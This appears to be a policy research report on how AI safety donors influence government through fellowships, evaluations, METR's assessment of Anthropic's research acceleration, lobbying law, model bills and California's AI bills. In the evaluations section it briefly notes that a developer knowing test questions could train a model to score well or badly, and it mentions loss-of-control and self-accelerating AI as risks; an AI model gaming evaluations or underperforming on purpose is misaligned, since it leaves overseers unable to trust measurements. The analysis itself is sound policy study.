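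In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He had promised in 2023 to put any returns into philanthropy. The transfer addresses the charge that he stood to profit personally, but it gives the charity a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

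How long this kind of influence lasts depends partly on who stays in government. Many officials who had wanted the specialists' advice left office when the president changed in 2025, but a fellow who has become a permanent member of staff may still be there when the next administration arrives.

### Who paid Ben Buchanan

The government can also borrow an expert from a university or think tank under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The expert's employer usually keeps paying the salary.

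Jason Matheny, the first director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), joined the Biden White House in March 2021. He brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write the administration's AI policies. Buchanan later played a leading part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding.

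The public, not a donor, paid for Buchanan's work as a White House adviser. The federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained. Open Philanthropy had earlier helped to build the research centre that employed both Buchanan and Matheny, which may be why Matheny knew to call him. Counting only the government salaries that donors subsidise would miss any influence Open Philanthropy had through the centre.

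In 2024 Senator Cruz complained to federal agencies that experts brought in under the act might be serving their organisations' funders. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had broken no laws or ethical rules and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that President Trump had used the same power to hire AI experts. The Trump administration later rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports, even though Anthropic had urged it to keep the controls.

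### Would governments have had the same advice anyway?

The funding may not have changed anyone's mind. The Examiner noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, and a graduate who worries about AI is more likely to apply for a fellowship on it. The Manne study largely avoids this problem by comparing judges with their own earlier decisions, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI fellows. If Horizon has more good finalists than places, it could run a better test by choosing among them by lot, then comparing where both groups work and what they recommend five years later.

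Even if fellows already held their views before they applied, the grants could still have political consequences. A fellowship can move someone from a laboratory in California to a Senate committee without changing their opinions. The effect depends on whether the committee would otherwise have hired someone with different views, or nobody at all.

Elected politicians also choose their advisers and can overrule them. The House Science Committee had a Horizon fellow in October 2023, and two months later its leaders sent their letter criticising AI safety research. But a politician's choice depends on who is available. An office that can't afford an AI specialist may take whichever one has a salary paid by someone else, so a donor can affect the choice by funding some kinds of expertise and not others.

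Zwetsloot's main defence was that Congress would otherwise depend on companies. He said that government offices need their own experts partly "to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying", and that he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. But TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for technology fellows, so Congress had other alternatives. Fellowships can also bring company experience into government, as they did when Blumenthal's fellow came straight from OpenAI.

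The advice still differed from what some companies wanted. Matheny, who by 2023 ran the RAND Corporation and sat on a trust that helps to govern Anthropic, recommended licensing to Congress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", while OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it. A senator who had heard only from the companies would have heard conflicting advice, and might have followed the company with more lobbyists.

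## Are evaluations of AI systems research or regulation?

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or is prevented from doing. It looks like the most scientific work that AI safety funders pay for, and a senator who gets conflicting advice from Anthropic and OpenAI might prefer a measurement to another opinion. The same test can also be a condition of release, since some governments now require developers to run evaluations and several companies have promised to add safeguards when a model scores too high.

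### From a hazard to a duty

An evaluator might test whether a new model can guide an amateur through an attack on a water-treatment plant. She could instead test whether the model gives bad medical advice or discriminates against job applicants. Her funder may have made that choice for her by paying for work on catastrophic risks.

Next she builds the test. She can't let amateurs attack a real plant, so she asks them to write plans, which engineers then mark. The model will look more dangerous than it is if the engineers forgive small mistakes, and safer than it is if they demand perfection. She also decides, ideally before seeing any results, how much better people must do with the model than without it before she calls it dangerous.

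She then gives 20 amateurs the model and another 20 only a search engine. The results depend on how long they have, what tools they can use and whether the developer has switched off the model's safeguards. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's full abilities "elicitation". In 2024, according to METR's *Updates*, the laboratory asked the American government's AI Safety Institute for fuller guidance on elicitation. Secrecy matters too, since a developer that knows the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a Google pilot in which the company could not see the outside evaluator's prompts.

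Five of the 20 people with the model produce a workable plan, compared with two of the 20 without it. The evaluator could truthfully report either that the model more than doubled the success rate or that she found no statistically significant effect. The difference isn't significant because, if the model had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in five.

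Nobody has to act on an evaluation score until a developer, a standards body or a legislature decides that a model scoring above a threshold needs stronger safeguards or must stay off the market.

### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so they must decide how much evidence is enough, and he thought this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he thought we should want to be more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

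In the water-plant case, suppose the evaluator estimates, from her trial and everything else she knows, a 10% chance that the model gives amateurs serious help. Delaying its release to add safeguards would cost $50 million and prevent any damage. If a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of damage, releasing it has an expected cost of $100 million, so delay is cheaper. If the damage would be only $200 million, the expected cost falls to $20 million and release is cheaper. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the break-even probability, which is the cost of delay divided by the damage, is 5% in the first and 25% in the second.

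Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report the 10% and let other people weigh the consequences. This is good advice for evaluators, but it removes only some of the value judgements. Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that scientists also make them while collecting data. In her example, pathologists in a dioxin study examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Someone has to classify the borderline slides before anyone can calculate a probability.

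The engineers marking the amateurs' plans face the same difficulty when a plan would work except for one wrong valve. The evaluator can publish the borderline plans and show how the result changes if she counts them, so that readers could see her judgement and substitute their own.

These judgements do not make the test a form of regulation, since researchers who test drugs and car seats make similar ones. But a legislature that adopts an evaluator's pass mark also adopts her view of which mistakes are worse, perhaps without noticing.

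### How scores acquire force

Companies were the first to attach duties to evaluation scores. In September 2023 METR published its case for "responsible scaling policies", under which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as tests show more dangerous abilities. Anthropic released its first such policy that month. METR says it prototyped the approach, and by February 2025 its list of published safety policies covered eight companies.

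A company can change its own policy, though. Anthropic calls its policy "a voluntary framework", and three new versions took effect in the ten weeks between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Promises of this kind become harder to break when a law requires the developer to keep them. California's SB 53 lets large developers choose their own thresholds, but makes them publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. (Anthropic has written a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so breaking its voluntary policy would not necessarily break the law.)

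The European Union goes further by requiring developers, under its AI Act, to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A code of practice explains how to do this. Companies that sign the code also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be acceptable or they can't find anyone qualified. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

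| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for these models | Evaluation by the developer, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to compliance | Outside evaluators as well, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force | A published safety framework, and disclosure of any role for outside evaluators |
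| New York RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect January 2027 | Published safety protocols and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, audits begin January 2028 | Independent audits of compliance, with published summaries |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal bill introduced in September 2025 | Testing in a Department of Energy programme before release |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Pledge by companies | Partnership with outside auditors or evaluators |

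Of these American states, only Illinois requires outside audits. According to MINT Research, its law covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The audits cover compliance, and an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedures without testing the model.

The federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bring testing closest to licensing, because developers could not lawfully release a model without taking part in the programme. Without such a law, the federal government can test American companies' models only if the companies agree.

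### Who wrote the wiring code?

American tax law has a precedent for a technical standard that becomes a legal requirement. In an example in the eCFR, an organisation researches and prints a code of minimum safety requirements for electrical wiring. Electricians use it widely, and several states make all or part of it mandatory. The organisation sometimes lobbies state legislators to adopt the code, and only the costs of doing so, such as travel and photocopying, count as lobbying expenses. The costs of research and printing do not, because the organisation wrote the code primarily for public safety and electricians used it voluntarily for that purpose.

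METR's idea for company safety policies has a similar history. Developers adopted such policies voluntarily, and California later required large developers to have them. By the reasoning in the wiring example, the cost of developing the idea would not become a lobbying expense just because a legislature later adopted it. That reasoning would apply less well to a test written mainly so that a bill could cite it.

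The tax definition of lobbying excludes agency rules, so the comments METR sent the Commerce Department in 2024 about a proposed rule on reporting AI development were not lobbying either. Written testimony to a legislature against a pending bill, however, is direct lobbying if the organisation volunteers it, though technical advice that a committee requests in writing is exempt. In September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident and how to anticipate others like it. Testimony on that subject could fall outside the definition if it took no view on specific legislation.

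The tax treatment is a poor guide to who influenced the wiring more. The lobbyist persuaded the state to adopt a mandatory code, but the engineers had decided how thick the cable must be.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR examined a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes it as the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. The worry is that AI systems that speed up their own development could leave people too little time to notice and fix problems.

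According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic had already told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report, which METR could read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

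METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

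| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The index combines scores from many benchmarks, and Anthropic adapted it from one built by Epoch AI. METR gave two possible reasons why the figure was lower when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

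METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. The cause matters for a threshold about AI-assisted research. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times, slightly less than double. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold therefore depended on how one attributed the extra speed and how much doubt one would tolerate. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with a doubling but doesn't establish one.

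Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is considerably better than silent censorship, but the public still has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR thought was open to several interpretations.

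On the same day, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, was more definite, writing that from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

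Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share listing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In a technical report dated 9 November, it had said that it did not consider a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

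The evidence doesn't establish that METR's assessment forced the change. Anthropic had already warned in an earlier amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reported on that warning on 2 November, three days before METR published. METR could still have influenced Anthropic before then, since its staff had been inside the company since August and Anthropic must have read the assessment before publication in order to redact it. METR and Anthropic may also have reached similar conclusions because they were looking at the same data.

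By then the threshold, which researchers had designed to track a danger, had acquired some legal weight through securities law. Anthropic's safety policy is voluntary, but the law penalises materially misleading statements in a prospectus, so investors were entitled to accurate information about the threshold.

### Do evaluators create demand for themselves?

People who measure a danger may benefit when others take it seriously. The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against internet censorship, makes this charge against the whole AI safety field. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), it describes a "reinforcing system" in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists who cover the risks, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. It adds that investors in AI companies support the institutions that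 assess those companies.

This is partly right. Coefficient Giving, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, gave Redwood Research $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW. Redwood's chief scientist then joined the METR researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists more than $34 million from Coefficient since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch built the index that Anthropic adapted and METR then analysed, so Coefficient has helped to pay for a measure used by both the company being assessed and its assessor.

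The charge fits METR less well. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. Its list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and the British government's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving is not on the list, though the list isn't exhaustive. METR does get a large amount of free access to the companies' models, which other customers pay for.

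Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that free tokens are money in another form. The essay, published two months before the assessment, also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR had told the press it had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end METR's access at any time.

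Gyges also suspects that Coefficient's money reaches METR through RAND. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records a $10 million gift from Coefficient to RAND in September 2025 for Canary, an evaluation project for which METR had also announced funding. But it shows only that RAND received the money. METR doesn't list the gift among its funding, and Gyges concedes having no proof of an understanding that METR would receive it.

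On independence, METR replies that the accuracy and impartiality of its assessments are its highest priority, and that it discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove. Under a similar standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Neither standard covers friendships, which are Gyges's main complaint.

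The best evidence about METR's independence is what it has published. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and concluded that the report did not "adequately" support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that criticism. The November assessment is weaker evidence, because Anthropic's chief executive had been warning publicly about the same acceleration since September and may have welcomed the result.

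There is also evidence that evaluators don't simply find the dangers they want to publicize. METR called the risks from Anthropic's July models low. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's technical staff, had forecast a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR still reported a factor close to two.

That doesn't remove the incentive. METR would probably find it harder to raise money if it reported for five years running that there was nothing to worry about. It also expects its work to inform policy, writing in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that its research would "feed directly into company risk management and government risk tracking". Other groups openly ask for mandates. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, endorsed the Illinois bill that now requires them. Fire-safety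 engineers presumably favour fire inspections too, and that interest is a reason to check their evidence rather than dismiss the danger.

### When governments run the tests

A government evaluator doesn't depend on donors, but it has a different problem with independence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests American models under voluntary agreements, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no statute sets out its responsibilities.

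According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out a new executive order. According to press reports in November, the centre's staff were answering to the White House. If so, officials with a political interest in the results can decide whether to publish them. Anthropic, by contrast, had to let METR disclose that there were redactions.

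Government evaluators also choose which hazards to test for. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) defended the centre partly by noting that it had publicised how Chinese models compared with American ones and had found security weaknesses. These findings appeal to a senator partly because they help the United States compete with China, though the measurements may be sound.

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Semafor that building safeguards is a natural role for philanthropy because governments move more slowly, and that "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". He also said that the British and American institutes have struggled to keep staff. Private and public evaluators are not entirely separate, since Britain's institute helps fund METR.

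In the EU, an evaluation can be an act of regulation. The AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to test a general-purpose model when it needs to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. METR already has a contract to advise the office on methods for assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems. A donor could fund a researcher to run the same test at Anthropic that she would run for the Commission, but the company would not have to give her access.

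## Are policy briefs and draft laws research or advocacy?

The evaluator who tested whether a model helps amateurs attack a water plant will probably want officials to act on her findings, or at least know about them. She could summarise every study on the subject and let senators draw their own conclusions, or she could write a complete bill that they would only have to vote on.

Most policy documents fall somewhere between a summary and a bill. The table lists six in order of how much of the decision the author makes for the reader. In each example, the evaluator works for an American charity that uses the spending test, and nobody asked her to write. She sends the comment to an agency and the other documents to senators.

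| Document | What the reader still has to decide | Is it lobbying? |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Whether to do anything, and what | No |
| Brief with three options and no favourite | Which option to take, if any | No |
| Brief recommending that Congress require a particular test | Whether to agree, and how to word the law | Yes, unless it gives a full and fair account |
| Comment on an agency's proposed testing rule | Whether to change the rule | No |
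| Draft clause for a Senate bill | Whether to add it | Usually |
| Complete bill | Whether to introduce it and pass it | Usually |

Documents further down the table do not always give their authors more influence. A comment that persuades an agency to change one number can affect every AI developer in the country, while most bills never get out of committee, whoever wrote them. The brief with three options may also offer less choice than it seems to. If all three are kinds of testing, a senator who relies on the brief may never consider making developers pay for the damage instead. Readers of a brief with one recommendation can at least see what its author wants and discount it accordingly.

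Drafting a law also takes research. An evaluator can report that a model gives amateurs "serious help", but a law has to define that phrase precisely enough for a court to apply it. If she can't find a definition that covers the dangerous models and leaves out the harmless ones, she has learned something about her evidence. Asking a senator to introduce the draft is still advocacy.

### Proposals, requests and letters to agencies

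A charity can't avoid the lobbying rules by writing before there is a bill. The eCFR definition of "specific legislation" includes any specific legislative proposal that the organisation supports or opposes. In one example, a group in State A reports that State Z has passed a law and urges readers to ask their legislators for the same law. The appeal is lobbying even though nobody has introduced such a bill in State A. A charity that writes to Texas legislators recommending a copy of California's SB 53 would also be lobbying, even if nobody in Texas had proposed one.

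A vague enough request falls outside the definition of lobbying. In another example, a pamphlet asks the public to send legislators a coupon supporting "a drug-free America", which isn't lobbying because the slogan doesn't refer to any particular proposal. The regulation doesn't specify how detailed a proposal must be, so it is hard to classify a sentence like "Congress should require safety tests for advanced AI". A cautious charity therefore has a reason to keep its recommendations general, which also makes them less useful to people writing laws.

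The exemption for technical advice applies only if a legislative body or committee asks in writing, so a request from one senator's assistant is not enough. Under a companion regulation for private foundations, every member of the committee must also be able to see the answer, and the charity should generally offer opinions only if the committee asked for them or they bear directly on its request. The same draft clause could therefore count as lobbying if the charity volunteers it but be exempt if the committee first asks in writing for help with the wording. The rule lets legislators get expert help, but it also gives an advantage to charities that have a friend chairing a committee.

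In the regulation's example, a state passes a law requiring day-care providers to hold licences, and a week later an organisation writes to the responsible agency proposing detailed rules. The letter isn't lobbying, even if the agency didn't ask for it and adopts every word. Many statutes leave the important details to agencies, so the organisation may have had more influence on day care than the people who lobbied for the law.

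### Bills that somebody else wrote

Legislators often use outside drafts. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of these "model" bills. USA Today and the Republic used an algorithm to compare known model bills with nearly a million bills introduced over eight years in Congress and all 50 states. At least 10,000 were almost entirely copied from model bills, and more than 2,100 of those became law.

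The method finds matching text, so it misses bills that borrow an idea but reword it, and the true number is probably higher. The count doesn't establish that copying helps a bill pass. About a fifth of the copied bills became law, which may be no better than the usual rate in state legislatures.

The reporters also interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had used a model bill, but 20 did not know where their bill came from or claimed to have written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had sponsored 72 copied bills, but only one as the main sponsor. He told the reporters he would reconsider his support for two of them.

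Defenders of model bills think any problem lies in the secrecy. Model bills have also required sex offenders to register and made it easier for soldiers to vote. Allison Anderman of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, said that "this is how all laws are written".

The newspapers presented their count as the first of its kind. Farrell (2019) disagreed in *The Lavatories of Democracy*, citing earlier work by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez on the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). ALEC brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to write model bills. It is a charity, and companies can deduct their membership fees from their taxes.

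*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) examines which states used ALEC's drafts. It combines a leaked internal list of 231 ALEC bills that states enacted in 1995 with a survey of state legislators from the same year. States passed more of the bills when their legislators spent less of their time on policy and more on campaigning or helping constituents. The paper's model predicts about 14 enactments in the state where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most. The median state passed three.

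Politics also mattered, with the model predicting eight enactments in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. Hertel-Fernandez concluded that ALEC succeeded by doing legislators' work for them, especially when they already agreed with it. Tommy Thompson, later governor of Wisconsin, recalled that he would take ALEC's ideas home and "disguise them a little bit". ALEC supplied research along with its drafts. In the early 1990s, it reported that it answered 100 to 200 research requests from legislators every month and provided expert witnesses for hearings.

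The study covers only 49 states in a single year, and ALEC had a reason to exaggerate its list of successes. A correlation also can't show what the states would have done without the drafts. But the explanation is plausible, and it would apply strongly to AI, because very few state legislators have staff who could define a "frontier model". Legislators may not need an outside group to write that definition, though, since they can copy another state. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53.

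### Grants and the comments that follow

Companies can also pay for other people's comments on federal rules. Before an agency finalizes a rule, it must accept and consider public comments. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of donations by foundations linked to large American companies.

"Hall of Mirrors" found that a non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the previous year. If the non-profit would otherwise have had a 1% chance of joining the company, the grant would raise that to about 1.8%. The estimate compares each non-profit and company with the same pair in other years, so it doesn't simply reflect a constant interest in the same subjects. On average, about 10% of a company's comments had a matching comment from a non-profit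 it had recently funded.

Companies' and grantees' comments also became more similar after a grant. Bertrand and colleagues measured this with software that compares wording, and checked that the pairs were not using similar words to express opposite opinions. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comment and more likely to cite the company by name. This shows that the company got more attention, though not necessarily the rule it wanted.

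Charities may change their opinions for money, or companies may give money to charities that already agree with them and could not otherwise afford to comment. Bertrand and colleagues accept that the second explanation is possible but doubt that it could explain everything, because a company would have to find a charity that happened to agree with it on one narrow subject and donate just in time. Even if the second explanation is right, an official who doesn't know about the grant may mistake the charity's comment for independent support.

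*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount equal to 35% of what companies and others spent on federal lobbying.

AI safety foundations don't sell a product that the rules would affect, so we can learn little about them from the 76% figure. But officials could misread their grantees' comments in the same way. If five organisations with the same main donor recommend the same testing rule, an agency may think it has five independent opinions. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, which makes the connection easier to find, but an official still has to look for it. A line in each comment naming the organisation's largest donors would help more.

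### California's two AI bills

State Senator Scott Wiener's two AI bills can be roughly compared, since advocates brought forward the draft of one and the other followed an expert report. In California, a bill's "sponsor" can be an outside group that helps develop it and then lobbies for it.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security Action California | Secure AI Project, Encode, Economic Security Action California |
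| Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audits | Yes | No |
| Developers must be able to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation that does harm | $1 million per violation |
| Governor Newsom's decision | Veto | Signature |

Research funding had helped build one of SB 1047's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Open Philanthropy had given about $10 million to the Center for AI Safety, the charity that set up the Action Fund. Another sponsor, Economic Security Action California, came from a different network that focuses mainly on economic policy. The public record doesn't show which parts of the bill were written by the sponsors, by Wiener's staff, or by the state lawyers who put bills into legal form.

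Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He then consulted a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. Their final report took no position on any particular legislation, so a charity could probably have sent it to every state legislator without this counting as lobbying. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

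The history of SB 53's text does not strongly support the conclusion that research succeeded where advocacy had failed. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025 as a short statement of intent. In February, about four months before Newsom's experts published their final report, he added whistleblower protections from SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. The requirements he added in July, after the report, also had earlier versions in SB 1047. The report seems to have contributed less to the ideas than to their reputation. Newsom could sign a bill that resembled his own experts' advice, some of which came from a critic of SB 1047.

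SB 53 also required much less of developers than SB 1047 had. The experts had favoured independent assessments of AI models, but Wiener dropped a requirement for outside audits before the final vote. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed SB 53. Large developers already had new duties under the EU's AI Act, so publishing a safety plan would take little extra work. And in July 2025 the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a measure to stop states from regulating AI, which made it harder to argue that California should wait for Congress.

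Two bills are too few to show how much the report and the advocacy each mattered. Advocates backed both bills, though, and two of the three sponsors were the same. If they had given up after the veto, the report might have had no bill to influence. Newsom might have signed a weak bill even if he had never asked for the report, or he might have found another reason to refuse.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

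RAND, the research institute that evaluated the Gates Foundation's teaching programme, had a more direct part in American AI policy. On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in the White House, testified to a Senate subcommittee. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), his testimony, made six recommendations, including one that suggested security requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden signed his executive order on AI 41 days later, using the same number as a threshold for reporting.

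In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft the order. Citing Politico, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, on safety and security (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He also claimed that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations.

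That claim is too strong, as a comparison of the two texts shows.

| What Alstott recommended | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters should report them, secure them and check who uses them | Required reports on clusters, and proposed checks on foreign customers |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations should follow security procedures | Required developers to report their security measures |
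| Independent assessors should examine these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Required developers to report the results of their own safety tests |
| Companies and government should have a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Created no general safe harbour |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and the machines that make it should check their customers | Set up a screening framework that federally funded researchers would have to use |
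| Sellers should screen DNA above a certain length for dangerous sequences | Covered by the same framework |

The largest difference is in the third row. Alstott had described something close to licensing, but the order gave the government no power to stop a release. The order required owners to report the location and computing power of their clusters, according to Data Center Dynamics. Its threshold for reporting a cluster was well above the 10,000 chips Alstott had suggested. White House officials seem to have taken much of Alstott's proposed structure and weakened its most demanding part.

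The match doesn't show who thought of each idea first. Alstott may have told the Senate what the White House was already considering, or both may have drawn on other grantees' published research on compute thresholds. According to Cruz's letter, a RAND spokesperson described RAND's work as initial recommendations for some of the provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order, and that its researchers had provided expertise when policymakers asked for it.

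Open Philanthropy supported RAND's work on AI with two gifts in 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy wrote that the first, $5.5 million in April, would pay for a training programme and for research to produce "information that policymakers need to make wise decisions". The second, $10.5 million, came in October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Biden signed the order that month, so the second gift probably paid for little of the drafting.

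Luke Muehlhauser, who had published his own list of AI policy ideas that April, recommended both gifts. This shows that the funder cared about policy, but not that it told RAND what to propose. In a later dispute with David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, the funder answered critics of its AI grants by saying in general terms that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing the risks (Fortune, 2025).

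None of the reported drafting would be lobbying under charity tax law, because an executive order is not legislation. If RAND had volunteered the same text to senators as a bill, that would normally have counted as lobbying. Alstott's testimony might have been exempt if the subcommittee had asked in writing for his recommendations. RAND's lobbying expenses could therefore leave out the most important example of the funder's influence.

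The influence was large and quick, but it didn't last. An April 2024 RAND paper warned that a new president could overturn the order, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration objected to its "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" (Fortune, 2025). He could not have repealed a law without votes in both houses of Congress.

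The main thing that survived was the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to carry out parts of the order. The Trump administration kept it under the name CAISI. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test some models before release, according to Fortune (2026). By then the administration was alarmed that Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and was reportedly considering more oversight. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, it even toyed with licensing the most powerful models. The president instead issued a much milder order on 2 June. Third Way (2026), a centre-left think tank, complained the same day that presidents had built up and torn down the rules for advanced AI several times since 2023 "simply by the stroke of a pen".

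## What does advocacy achieve that research does not?

Congress rarely repeals its own laws, and Jason Green-Lowe cites the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI as a reason to concentrate on Congress. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small 501(c)(4) organisation in Washington that lobbied for strong AI safety laws. In 2025, after the main AI safety funders had declined to keep the centre going, he wrote seven essays arguing that donors fund far too much research and far too little advocacy.

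He ranks work by how far it is from his goal of changing AI companies' incentives. Passing a law is zero steps away, pressing politicians to pass it is one, and drafting it is two. He puts most AI governance research three or four steps away, because it comments on other people's proposals or discusses the subject in general terms. This research has no effect unless someone drafts a bill and someone takes it to a politician.

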